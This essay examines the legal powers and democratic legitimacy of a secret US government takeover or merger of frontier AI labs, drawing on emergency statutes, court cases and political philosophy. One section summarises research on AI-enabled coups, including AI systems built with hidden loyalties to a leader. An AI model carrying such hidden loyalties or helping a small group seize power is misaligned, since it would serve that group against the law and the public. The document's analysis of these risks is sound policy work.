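Franklin Roosevelt became president on Saturday, March 4, 1933, during a banking panic. Most states had already closed their banks or limited withdrawals. At 1 a.m. on Monday he issued a proclamation that closed every bank in the country until Thursday and stopped them from paying out gold. He cited the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 as his authority, although the country was not at war. Government lawyers had drafted a similar proclamation for his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, who doubted that the act covered peacetime and wouldn't issue the proclamation without Roosevelt's agreement.

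Some of Hoover's Treasury officials stayed on to help the new administration write a bill. They drew on drafts that Walter Wyatt, the Federal Reserve Board's chief lawyer, had prepared in the previous weeks. Congress met at noon on Thursday, March 9. The House had only one copy of the bill, so members heard it read aloud, debated it for about 40 minutes and passed it by a voice vote. The Senate approved it by 73 votes to 7, and Roosevelt signed the Emergency Banking Act that evening. Banks began to reopen on March 13, and many customers lined up to put their cash back.

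The Act approved everything Roosevelt had done under the 1917 law since taking office, so he could stop bank withdrawals first, on doubtful authority, and get proper authority three days later. Most bankers wanted the closure, and nobody with much money at stake rushed to court, whereas the owners of an AI lab would probably sue within those three days.

A clause written hurriedly during the banking panic extended the president's economic powers from wartime to any national emergency he declared, with no time limit. In the 1970s a Senate committee found four obsolete emergencies still in force, including Roosevelt's banking emergency, according to Goitein. Congress responded with the rules on publishing and renewing declarations, and then moved the peacetime economic powers into a separate law.

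### Presidential emergency action documents

Since Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, the White House has kept secret draft orders for the president to sign in a catastrophe. Officials wrote the first of these presidential emergency action documents for use after a Soviet nuclear strike.

Most of what outsiders know about recent presidential emergency action documents comes from the Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022). It draws on more than 500 pages that George W. Bush's presidential library released about the 2004, 2006 and 2008 reviews of these documents. The library withheld another 6,000 pages as classified. Bush's staff added eight emergency action documents, bringing the total to 56. As of 2022, nobody had leaked or declassified any of the 56, and no president had used one.

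Official reports from the 1960s describe early versions that would have let the president detain "dangerous persons", censor the news and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. At least one document in the Bush review still seems to have concerned habeas corpus, because lawyers were revising it after a recent Supreme Court decision, according to a June 2008 memo. At least four others appear to have concerned control of communications. The released records end in 2008, before any of today's frontier labs existed, so they can't show whether anyone has since drafted an order about AI companies.

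These documents don't fit the leak rate of 1% per person per year used earlier as an illustration. If a hundred people had known their contents, that rate would have produced about one leak a year, yet none had occurred in more than sixty years. But Abramsky (2026) writes in *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy* that only a handful of White House lawyers and cabinet members are thought to have access, and that they may not even acknowledge that the documents exist. Nobody could make a fortune from knowing their contents, either. A draft order to merge AI labs might stay secret just as long in the same files, but the engineers and suppliers who would carry it out couldn't rehearse it.

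The Brennan Center found no sign that Bush's staff consulted Congress during the reviews, and reports that presidents have kept the documents from lawmakers generally. It worries that the drafts claim powers that no statute grants. People who regard the documents as ordinary planning reply that publishing them would show enemies how the country would respond to a disaster. They add that Congress knows about the documents and pays to keep them up to date, though they concede there is no evidence that the relevant committees have seen them. They also point out that federal courts can rule only on actual disputes, so no judge could approve a draft in advance.

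Much of this disagreement disappears if a draft's operational details are separate from its legal argument. An enemy could use a list of sites and dates, but would learn very little from a memo on whether the president may seize a company. Goitein asks that the president show the oversight committees the documents and the legal analysis behind them, which is a narrower request than publication.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

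The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law people mention most often in connection with AI labs, and the one the Department of War threatened to use against Anthropic. Title I, its best-known part, lets the president make a company accept government contracts and put them ahead of its other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he may do this when he deems it necessary or appropriate for national defense. For scarce materials, which might include AI chips, he must also find that they are essential to defense and that the government could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

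Under Title I, officials could make a lab do the government's work first, and could perhaps steer chips toward that work. The lab's shareholders would keep their shares and its managers would keep their jobs. The regulations let a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, so a lab told to build a model without its usual safeguards could argue that it doesn't sell such a product.

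Title III lets the government offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments. The administration could use them to buy influence, but a lab can decline the money.

Title VII is more useful for consolidation than it looks. It lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with the government and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for carrying those agreements out. Labs could in principle use such an agreement to share safety research, pool hardware or slow down together. Title VII also lets the government keep a reserve of industry executives it can call into service, which might help it find someone to run a merged lab.

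These agreements take time to prepare. In June 2026 Trump invoked this part of the law so that munitions makers could work together on shortages. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible, saying that he had been working on it since around September. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also reports nine months of preparation. An agreement also can't be secret, because the attorney general must publish a finding that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.

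The power best suited to a takeover was in Title II of the original Act, which let the president requisition property. Congress let it expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

The rest of the Act may also expire. In September 2026 Congress moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11. The House's annual defense bill, which passed by 216 votes to 212, would renew the law through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. The Senate's version had stalled by late October, when The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) described another short extension of expiring programs as one of the likelier outcomes. A separate House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0, would let the president issue priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The declaration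 would give labs a public signal to watch for.

The Defense Production Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and for several weeks in the fall of 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't give priority to new contracts. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* explains that they can arguably still place priority orders under umbrella contracts that had priority status before the lapse. A government worried about a lapse could therefore sign such contracts with the labs now. The section on voluntary agreements would also stay in force, since the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few with no expiry date. Another permanent section protects companies from being sued for obeying an order under the Act, which would matter to a cloud company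 that had to choose between the government and its biggest customer.

### Freezing, licensing and cutting the wires

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, if he first declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Several labs have foreign investors and all of them have foreign customers, so a creative lawyer could probably find a qualifying foreign interest. The president could use the Act to stop a lab from sending its weights to a buyer in another country. He can freeze property under the Act but can't take ownership of it, except for certain foreign-owned property during armed hostilities or after an attack. The Act also exempts informational materials such as films and publications, and a lab would certainly argue that its weights qualify.

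Creative readings of the law have fared poorly in court lately. Goitein told Abramsky that the Supreme Court had considered four of Trump's actions that relied on declared emergencies, including his tariffs. Each time, it ruled that the law he cited didn't give him the power he claimed, without deciding whether he had been right to declare an emergency.

Export controls are the fastest option. The Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring a license to export a particular item. The letter takes effect when the company receives it, with no public notice or hearing. Nvidia got one in August 2022 about selling its best AI chips to China and Russia, and a frontier lab got one in June 2026. Under these rules, letting a foreign citizen see controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States, so a letter could immediately bar many of a lab's own researchers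 from accessing its weights. But the rules mostly don't apply to information that is already public, so a letter would stop a private transfer abroad more reliably than it would stop a lab from posting its weights online.

Section 706 of the Communications Act also lets the president close or take control of "any facility or station for wire communication" once he proclaims a state or threat of war. The power descends from the one Woodrow Wilson used to take over radio stations in 1917. The Brennan Center warns that a president might apply it to the internet, and one of Bush's officials wrote in the files that the section was "very broad". Cutting a data center's network links would keep the weights inside, but it would also cut off all the lab's customers, and perhaps some hospitals and banks that rented machines in the same building.

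### Could any of these force a merger?

None of these powers lets a president order the owners of one lab to combine it with another. He can make a lab work for the government, block its exports, freeze some foreign dealings and perhaps disconnect it. Using enough of these powers, he might get much of what the first section called operational control without ownership. Transferring the shares or replacing the directors would require a new statute or the owners' consent.

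A little-known clause in the military draft law comes closest to allowing a forced consolidation. If a company refuses to fill an order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, the president can take over its plant and run it, in return for fair compensation. In principle, one agency could end up running several labs. But each lab would have to refuse an order first, so it would have notice and could easily avoid a takeover by filling the order. The clause is also limited to "articles or materials", and it is doubtful that this includes access to a chatbot.

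### Truman and the steel mills

A president might decide to seize the labs anyway, on the theory that his office gives him whatever power an emergency requires. Harry Truman tried this during the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, hours before a planned strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government, so the seizure took effect almost at once.

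The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. Another judge ruled against Truman on April 29, and on June 2 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The government had held the mills for less than eight weeks. After it returned them, the steelworkers went on strike for most of the summer.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. The Defense Production Act still had its requisition title in 1952, but the government's lawyers said that using it would have taken too long. This argument didn't help them, because it showed that Congress had already set a procedure. Justice Robert Jackson argued, in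 an opinion that judges now cite more often than Black's, that a president is strongest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he defies its wishes. He also wrote that being commander in chief of the armed forces did not make Truman commander in chief of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

Truman told Congress about the seizure the next morning and invited it to act. Congress did nothing, although it had approved Roosevelt's actions after a similar request in 1933. A president who seized AI labs and hoped for approval afterwards would risk the same inaction.

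Although eight weeks is quick for a court, it is a long time at an AI lab. Sawyer's managers changed very little at the mills, so the mills were easy to hand back. If officials had copied a lab's weights in the first week, a court could order the officials to delete the copies, but it couldn't make them forget how the model worked. Mark Medish, a former national security official whom Abramsky interviewed, doubts that courts can stop the executive in time on national security matters. The lab might win only after the government had what it wanted. But engineers who expected the government to lose might work slowly on purpose for those eight weeks.

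Money is another limit. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that because only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorize the seizure. But a permanent fund created in 1956 now pays court judgments against the United States, so a president could seize the labs first and leave compensation for later. With more than a trillion dollars of private money in the industry, that compensation could be very large, and the dispute over what the labs had been worth might last as long as the one over Fannie Mae.

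### Yachts, houses and model weights

Even if Congress passed a law allowing a takeover, the government would still have to decide whether to hold a hearing before seizing anything. Constitutional due process normally requires one, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions for property that can disappear.

In 1972 police in Puerto Rico seized a yacht on which they had found marijuana, without warning its owner. The owner, a leasing company that knew nothing about the drugs, learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the yacht for unpaid rent. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974). One of its main reasons was that an owner with advance warning could have moved the yacht out of reach, hidden it or destroyed it.

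The Court reached the opposite result in a case about a house, *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Police in Hawaii had found drugs there in 1985, and more than four years later federal officials seized the house and its land without telling the owner. Five of the nine justices held that he should have had a hearing first. Land can't be moved, and the government could have stopped him from selling or damaging it with a court order or a notice in the property records.

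Model weights are more like the yacht than the house because they can be moved before the government seizes them. They are harder to secure than a yacht because they can also be copied. A data center is much closer to the house. Its chips can be moved, but removing thousands of them takes trucks and days, and somebody would notice. Shares in a lab can't be moved out of reach either if a court orders the company not to register transfers.

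If judges accepted these comparisons, officials could lock the weights without warning but would need a hearing before taking the buildings or the company. That would suit a careful government, since it needs surprise only to secure the weights. The hearing could follow within days, while the weights were still locked. Congress created a similar procedure for trade secrets in 2016. A court can order the seizure of stolen secrets without notice if the thief would otherwise hide or spread them, and it must hold a hearing within seven days.

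The courts might not allow this. Both seizures rested on statutes about property used in crimes, and a lab facing consolidation might have done nothing wrong. The majority in the Hawaii case also gave weight to whether a less severe measure would have worked. A lab could argue that a temporary ban on copying its weights would be enough, without the government taking them. The government would struggle to answer that argument if the lab had a good record of obeying orders, but not if someone had just sent a copy of the weights abroad.

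### From a signed order to actual control

A legally sound order that has already been drafted could go from the president's desk to a lab's lawyers within an hour. The lab could send its weights abroad in less time than that. Delivering the order quickly would therefore hurt the government if nobody had locked the accounts yet, because it would warn the lab while the weights could still be moved.

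Officials would need to lock the accounts before notifying the lab. Cloud companies could lock the machines the lab rents, perhaps in minutes, if their engineers already knew which accounts mattered. Somebody would have to be in the building to lock the machines the lab runs itself.

Stopping things is also much faster than running them. Roosevelt closed every bank in the country overnight, but examiners had to decide bank by bank which ones were fit to reopen. Freezing a lab would similarly need a few people with the right passwords, while taking it over would mean finding every copy of the weights. These would include copies on the servers that run the model for customers, backups, and unfinished versions saved during training. Some might be in other countries, where a local court could rule differently. Finding them all could take weeks, and officials could never be sure they hadn't missed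 one.

The government would also need the lab's staff to keep working. A priority order under the Defense Production Act binds the company, but nothing in the Act stops its researchers from resigning. When Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer seized the steel mills in 1952, he had them running under government control on the first night because their managers agreed to stay at work while the companies' lawyers sued him. A lab's staff might not agree to stay after a dawn raid.

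| Step | Plausible time | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and delivering a drafted order | An hour or so | Second thoughts about the legal basis |
| Locking known accounts | Minutes to a day | Machines that the lab runs itself |
| Finding all copies of the weights | Weeks | Backups, foreign data centers |
| Running the lab normally | Months, if at all | Resignations, lawsuits |

These times are guesses because nobody has tried this. The second row matters most for the notice window, and its timing depends more on preparation at the cloud companies than on anything the president's lawyers could draft.

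### Could Britain do it faster?

British ministers have broader powers on paper. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. They must believe that an emergency threatens serious harm and that existing laws may be too slow or too weak. The regulations can take effect immediately, but they lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers would have to defend a takeover in Parliament within a week, much sooner than an American president would have to persuade anyone. British ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

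Parliament can also pass a law in a day. In April 2025 ministers feared that Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, would let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go cold, which might have ruined them. They announced on a Friday that Parliament would meet the next day. By Saturday evening it had passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which let ministers enter a steel company's plants by force and direct how the company used them. Jingye kept its shares. Finding and paying for enough coal and iron ore to keep the furnaces lit then took the government longer than passing the law.

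Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain is one of the few countries outside the United States with a frontier lab to take over. But DeepMind belongs to an American company, and its models run on that company's machines. British officials could be in its offices within a day, but someone in California could already have shut off the accounts by then.

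## Can a secretly prepared takeover be democratically legitimate?

Even if a president found a statute that covered a takeover of the AI labs, and officials locked every account before the labs heard anything, he might have had no right to make that decision alone. Political philosophers call such a right legitimacy. Roughly, an order is democratically legitimate if the people it binds, or representatives they can remove, authorized somebody to give it and can hold that person responsible afterwards. A legal order can fail this test, since a president can stretch an old law to do something that no voter or legislator ever considered. Good results don't make an order legitimate either, just as a general who seizes power doesn't gain a right to it by governing well.

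The case for preparing a consolidation in secret rests on five premises. This is a reconstruction, and no single author is responsible for it:

1. Consolidating the labs is justified.
2. Advance notice would defeat the consolidation.
3. Secret preparation would prevent that.
4. No open method would do as well.
5. Approval after the takeover can supply the public's consent.

### Testing the premises

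Secrecy leaves very few people to decide whether consolidation is justified. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) points out that anyone who defends a very secret policy has to trust a few officials to choose the right goal as well as the right means. He imagines health officials who hide a new virus to avoid a panic. They may know more than anyone about the virus, but they have no special skill at weighing a panic against people's wish to protect themselves. Similarly, officials who test AI models might know best how dangerous a model is, but that wouldn't qualify them to decide whether the danger justifies ending competition between the labs.

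The president might also rely on evidence that nobody else could see. Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a US attorney general who said warrantless surveillance had helped protect the country from terrorists but that he couldn't give examples because the program was classified. A president could similarly defend a merger by citing a classified test result. Without seeing the result, citizens would risk either believing a false claim or rejecting a true one.

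Whether notice would defeat the consolidation depends on what the government wants. If it wants exclusive control of the weights, notice would probably make that impossible. Notice would do much less harm if the government mainly wanted to slow down training, because it could do that by supervising the data centers, which no lab can hide or quickly replace.

Secret preparation would prevent preemptive moves only if the plan didn't leak and the labs didn't already suspect it. Even a well-kept secret may not be enough, as India's surprise withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016 showed.

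The claim that no open method would do as well matters more than these three, because the argument fails without it even if all three are true. The obvious alternative is for Congress to pass an enabling law openly and for only the operational plan to be secret. The United States used roughly this method with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Deciding whether an open method does "as well" also involves a choice about values. Suppose a secret plan had an 80% chance of securing every copy of the weights and an open law had 60%. The open law would do worse, but many people would accept a 20-point difference to keep the decision with Congress. Defenders of secrecy have to say how large a difference would justify it, and officials who would like to act without constraints are badly placed to judge that.

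The premise about approval afterwards matters just as much. Without it, the other four premises show at most that a secret takeover would be useful and that no alternative would work as well.

### Could the government announce its rule?

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". An action's maxim is the general rule behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* discusses his example of a large state whose territory is divided by a smaller one it wants to absorb. The large state can't announce a rule of absorbing such neighbors, because the small states would unite against it first. Kant took this as a sign that the rule is unjust.

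AI labs are in a similar position to the small states. If a government announced that it would take over any lab whose models it wanted, the labs would race, leave or publish their weights.

But the same reasoning seems to condemn police raids. Announcing the date of a raid on the local mafia would defeat its purpose, yet few people think surprise raids are unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the result depends on how generally one states the maxim. "We will raid this house on Tuesday" fails the test, but "The police may search a suspect's house without warning if a judge agrees" passes, and many countries have published a rule like it. A consolidation could also pass if the government published the conditions for a takeover and hid only the date. However, Kant never fixed how general the maxim should be, so an official could nearly always find a version vague enough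 to pass.

The test is also easier for the powerful to pass. Kant thought a ruler with irresistible power could announce that he would punish rebellion with death, because nobody could stop him. By that logic, a government with its own technicians in every data center could safely publish a plan to merge the labs, but being safe to publish wouldn't make the plan any fairer.

The philosopher David Luban suggests revising Kant's publicity test so that a policy's inability to survive publicity counts against it only when the people who would defeat it have morally good grounds. A lab that sent its weights abroad because it feared that the president would use them against his opponents would have much better grounds than one protecting its profits. The revised test allows a government to hide the date of a takeover, but not a purpose that the labs would be right to resist.

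### Deciding openly what to hide

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, took up the same problem in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). In a passage quoted in Mokrosinska's *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022), he wrote that some policies voters might want "could not be carried out as effectively or at all" in public. But voters can't hold officials responsible for things the voters know nothing about. Thompson saw this as a conflict within democracy, because citizens have a reason to want both the policy and control over it.

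His answer was that citizens can openly decide what kinds of things officials may hide, and why, without learning the hidden things. In an earlier book, he and Amy Gutmann had stated this as a rule. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens judge the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards.

A published enabling law with an unpublished date would meet this standard, but a sealed merger plan would not. Thompson accepted that even this much openness would defeat some policies, and the planners might say that theirs was one of them, because an enabling law would itself give the labs some warning. But this argument works only if the labs aren't already suspicious. Executives spent much of early 2026 discussing nationalization in public, so it would be hard to show that a law would be what alerted them.

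Pozen borrows a distinction between shallow and deep secrets from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if the public knows that officials are hiding something, and deep if the public doesn't know there is anything to find out. Most secrets fall somewhere between the two. A secret becomes shallower as more people know of it, as those people become more varied, and as they learn more and learn it sooner.

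Telling the public about a secret plan as soon as it has been carried out doesn't make the secret much shallower. Pozen would still count a CIA assassination plot as a deep secret if everyone heard about it immediately after the killing, because by then nobody could influence it. Similarly, the whole world would know about a dawn raid on the labs within hours, but the decision to carry it out would have been a deep secret for as long as anyone could have changed it.

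Pozen doubts that the public can consent to deep secrets. Voters can agree to a kind of secrecy in advance, let officials use it and judge the results afterward, but only if they have some idea of what they are agreeing to. An official might sincerely believe that the public would approve of the merger, but he couldn't check this without telling more people, which would make the secret shallower.

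Pozen argues that officials who can't tell the public should tell Congress. If they can't tell Congress, they should tell other agencies or, failing that, more people in their own. Congress is especially valuable because each party has a reason to expose the other's misconduct. Under existing law, presidents can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders from both parties. At the illustrative leak rate of 1% per person per year, telling eight more people for six months would carry about a 4% risk of a leak. That risk seems small enough to accept, since those eight would be the only people in on the plan who don't work for the president.

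Pozen also gives some rules of thumb for officials who believe they can't tell anyone. Their secrecy is less objectionable if they have clear legal authority, if there is a crisis, if their aims are narrow and uncontroversial, if disclosure would be very harmful, and if they admit everything soon afterwards. A sealed merger plan could meet the conditions about harm and later admission, and perhaps the one about a crisis. It would fail the condition about aims, because merging an industry worth more than a trillion dollars is neither narrow nor uncontroversial. It would also fail the one about authority, because no current statute lets a president merge the labs, and the planners would have to ask Congress to pass one.

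### Who would check the planners?

Even if voters had authorized some secrecy, someone would have to make sure officials didn't abuse it. Sagar examines three ways of doing this and finds that each has much the same problem, since citizens have to trust someone whose evidence they can't see.

They could demand that officials justify their secrecy. But the executive decides how much harm an explanation would do, so it can withhold the explanation on the same grounds as the original information. For decades, US governments wouldn't publish even the total intelligence budget. A former CIA director argued that publishing one figure would start a debate about what it included, and that the details would then come out. A White House could use the same argument to avoid saying whether it had a consolidation plan.

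Legislators and judges could inspect the plan on the public's behalf, but they would depend on the executive to show it to them. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the news that President George W. Bush had authorized warrantless wiretapping. Judges usually accept officials' predictions that disclosure would cause harm. Sagar also worries that even when overseers see everything, the president's allies may protect him, his opponents may use the secret for their own advantage, and citizens can't tell which is happening.

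Reviewing the decision afterwards looks more promising for a takeover than for most state secrets. Sagar objects that nobody can predict when a military secret will stop being dangerous, so the executive can postpone disclosure indefinitely. The date of a raid stops being sensitive once the raid is over, but the reasons for it might stay sensitive for much longer. If a test had shown how to build a weapon with a lab's model, the president could keep the results classified to protect the public or to hide how weak the results were.

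Sagar concludes that democracies actually rely on leaks, which he finds troubling because it makes accountability depend on the character of private individuals. With AI labs, a leak would also be unusually harmful, because an official who thought the plan was an abuse of power couldn't warn the public without warning the labs. This might deter a conscientious official from exposing a bad plan. It also means that one careless official could ruin a good plan by leaking it.

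### Does an emergency change the answer?

A president might reply that survival comes first. Gabriel Schoenfeld makes this argument for the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He calls self-preservation the most fundamental business of democratic government, and concludes that the secrecy was legitimate because self-preservation required it.

Mokrosinska disagrees. In her view, a government's authority depends on reasons that people can state and accept before it acts. Nobody can list every emergency in advance, and a government can always claim that a new one justifies going beyond the agreed limits. A power that rests on necessity therefore has no fixed limits. France gave its police emergency powers after terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015. Two weeks later, officials used those powers to search the homes of climate activists and put some of them under house arrest during a UN summit.

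Mokrosinska doesn't rule out secret government action. She borrows the philosopher David Owen's idea of vindication, in which people look back on a wrongful act and, all things considered, don't regret it. The act stays unauthorized, and nobody can count on vindication beforehand. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), a shorter version of her argument on the Blog of the APA, leaves open who should decide whether an act is vindicated. It could be the public, or prosecutors and courts by declining to punish.

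*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* develops another, more permissive argument of hers. People normally treat a valid order as binding because of who gave it, regardless of its content, so a government might be able to bind them by decisions whose contents it keeps secret. This would help an official who already had the authority to merge the labs and wanted to hide the date, but it wouldn't give that authority to an official who lacked it.

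The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are much friendlier to presidents. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures and courts can't keep up with a modern crisis and are usually right to defer to the executive, which has better information and can act faster. They think elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than the law does. Their argument supports acting fast on the day of a takeover, but it gives much less support to a plan that officials spent six months writing, since Congress can debate something in that time. And public opinion can't restrain a president during those months, because the public doesn't know about the plan. Posner and Vermeule also observe that presidents who want the public's trust can limit their own power, for example by giving jobs to members of the other party. A president could include members of the other party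 in the small group that plans a takeover.

Bruce Ackerman, another law professor, would let a president act at once but make the power hard to keep. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), written mainly about detention after terrorist attacks, he proposes that emergency powers lapse unless a majority of the legislature soon approves them. The legislature would then have to renew them every two months, first by 60%, then by 70%, and by 80% from then on. If these rules covered a takeover of the labs on March 1, the president would need a majority within a week or two, 60% by mid-May, 70% by mid-July and 80% by mid-September. From then on, 21 of 100 senators could end the takeover by voting against renewal.

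Ackerman's rules would suit a freeze on the labs' accounts much better than a merger. Officials can lift a freeze if a vote to extend it fails, but they could not fully undo a merger, because by July the labs' researchers would have read one another's code.

Oren Gross would rather have officials break the law openly than stretch it. In "Chaos and Rules" (2003), he argues that an official who believes a disaster requires an illegal act should commit it, admit it and let the public decide whether to approve or punish it. Not knowing what the public will decide should deter officials who aren't sure that the act is necessary. On this view, a president needn't pretend that the Defense Production Act covers a merger. He would say that he had no legal power to force one, publish his reasons and risk impeachment. But Gross's model works only if the public can still punish the official afterwards,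 and it might not be able to punish a president in sole control of the most capable AI models.

Elaine Scarry's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) argues that people can still act thoughtfully in an emergency if they do their thinking beforehand and turn it into habit. Someone trained in CPR acts within seconds because others worked out the steps long ago and taught them openly. Switzerland similarly debated and built fallout shelters for its population in peacetime. Scarry's approach would fit a takeover law that Congress had debated years earlier, and drills that the labs had joined. A sealed takeover plan, like the president's secret emergency documents, is also worked out in advance, but without the people it would bind.

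### Could outsiders tell it from a coup?

In a dawn raid, people would see federal officers at every lab, the most capable AI models under the president's control, and a Congress that had learned of the raid from television. They could see the same things whether the president wanted to prevent a catastrophe or never leave office.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this worry is more serious for AI than for other industries. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and some coups have failed because too many refused. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of this work instead. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to a leader rather than to the law, hidden loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group's exclusive access to capabilities that would help with a coup.

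A successful secret consolidation would deliberately create that exclusive access. Whoever ran the merged lab could also build hidden loyalties into its AI systems, with no rival lab and few outsiders able to look for them. Earlier takeovers gave presidents no comparable power. Nationalizing Mexico's banks, for example, gave José López Portillo no way to stay in office when his term ended.

Good intentions wouldn't solve this, because outsiders can't see them. But outsiders can see whether the president does things that a usurper would avoid. As an invented example, suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a president who seizes the labs wants to keep power illegally. Suppose also that half of honest presidents would tell the opposition's leaders beforehand, but only one usurper in twenty would. The chance that the president was a usurper would then fall to about 1% if he told them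 and rise to about 17% if he didn't. An honest president who keeps the plan completely secret therefore looks more like a usurper than he needs to.

Supporters of consolidation can reasonably reply that private control of these systems isn't democratic either. Nobody elected the labs' chief executives, yet they decide what the most capable models will do and who may use them. If one person's unaccountable control of such models is dangerous, it is dangerous in a company too. Davidson and colleagues include the heads of AI labs among the people who might attempt a coup. In the supporters' view, a government that waits for public permission leaves power with executives who never had that permission.

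This reply shows that somebody accountable should have authority over the labs, but not that a president gains that authority by acting in secret. Congress can regulate the labs openly or take shares in them, as Bernie Sanders has proposed. If Congress considers such a bill and refuses, a president who takes the labs anyway is overriding the public's representatives, much as Truman did with the steel mills. The labs' rivalry also limits what any one of them can do, and merging them would remove that limit.

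The case for a secret takeover is strongest when one lab has pulled far ahead and its managers seem about to use its models against the government. A surprise raid would then resemble an ordinary police operation, and waiting for a vote might be fatal. But this threat would justify only taking control of that lab's systems, under a judge's supervision if possible, not merging the other labs into it.

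### What is approval afterwards worth?

Congress approved Roosevelt's bank closure three days after he ordered it. If Congress likewise approved a merger of AI labs after the president had ordered it, the president would say the public had consented. The strength of that claim would depend on whether Congress could still refuse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a majority in Congress values separate labs at 60 and a merged lab at 40. If the president asked beforehand, Congress would say no. Now suppose he merges the labs first, and that the difficulty of undoing the merger subtracts 30 from the value of separating them. Separation is now worth only 30 to the majority, so Congress votes to keep the merged lab at 40. The vote would be free and sincere, but the same legislators would have rejected the merger before it happened.

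How strongly later approval counts as evidence of support therefore depends on the cost of undoing the merger. If that cost were 5, a Congress that didn't want the merger would prefer to separate the labs again, so a vote to keep them merged would be good evidence that it did want the merger. At any cost above 20, the vote can't show whether Congress wanted the merger or was stuck with it.

A government could easily reverse some parts of a consolidation by returning shares, reinstating directors and unlocking accounts. Rebuilding research teams that had resigned would be much harder, and so would dividing a model that several labs' staff had trained together. Some steps might also be dangerous to reverse. If the merged lab had trained a model far more capable than any before it, giving each company a copy could restart the race that the merger was meant to end, and deleting the model might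 leave a foreign rival ahead.

Congress's silence is even weaker evidence than a vote. Congress neither approved nor ended Truman's steel seizure. If a takeover continues until Congress stops it, a divided Congress would let it continue, because a bill to end it would need the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. If it lapses unless Congress votes to extend it, the president has to persuade a majority. Legislators would also need the evidence he relied on, and enough independence from the merged lab to vote against it. They might have neither if the evidence stayed classified and the government already depended on the lab's models.

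Congress could make its later approval more meaningful by settling in advance what would happen if it refused. It could require officials to keep the labs' staff and code apart until the vote, specify who would return the shares, and name the inspectors who would check that officials had deleted their copies of the weights. But Congress and the labs would then know that a takeover was possible, so the plan would no longer be a deep secret, even if the president could still hide the date.

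## What does surprise do to the trust of companies, staff, allies and rivals?

A vote in Congress might settle whether the public consented to a takeover of the AI labs, but it couldn't make anyone trust the government. Officials would still need the labs' researchers to come to work, other companies to answer questions honestly, allies to rely on American models, and rivals to believe U.S. statements about the merged lab.

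Two US government actions toward Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how surprise affects trust. In February the Pentagon threatened the company openly and set a deadline, and in June the Commerce Department sent it an order without warning. Neither was a takeover, since Anthropic kept its owners, managers and model weights.

### The Pentagon's deadline

In early 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was the only one the US military used for its most sensitive work. The company's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On Tuesday, February 24, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday evening to agree.

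Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) made the ultimatum public the day Hegseth issued it. If Amodei refused, Hegseth might cut Anthropic off from military business and designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that could sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the safeguards.

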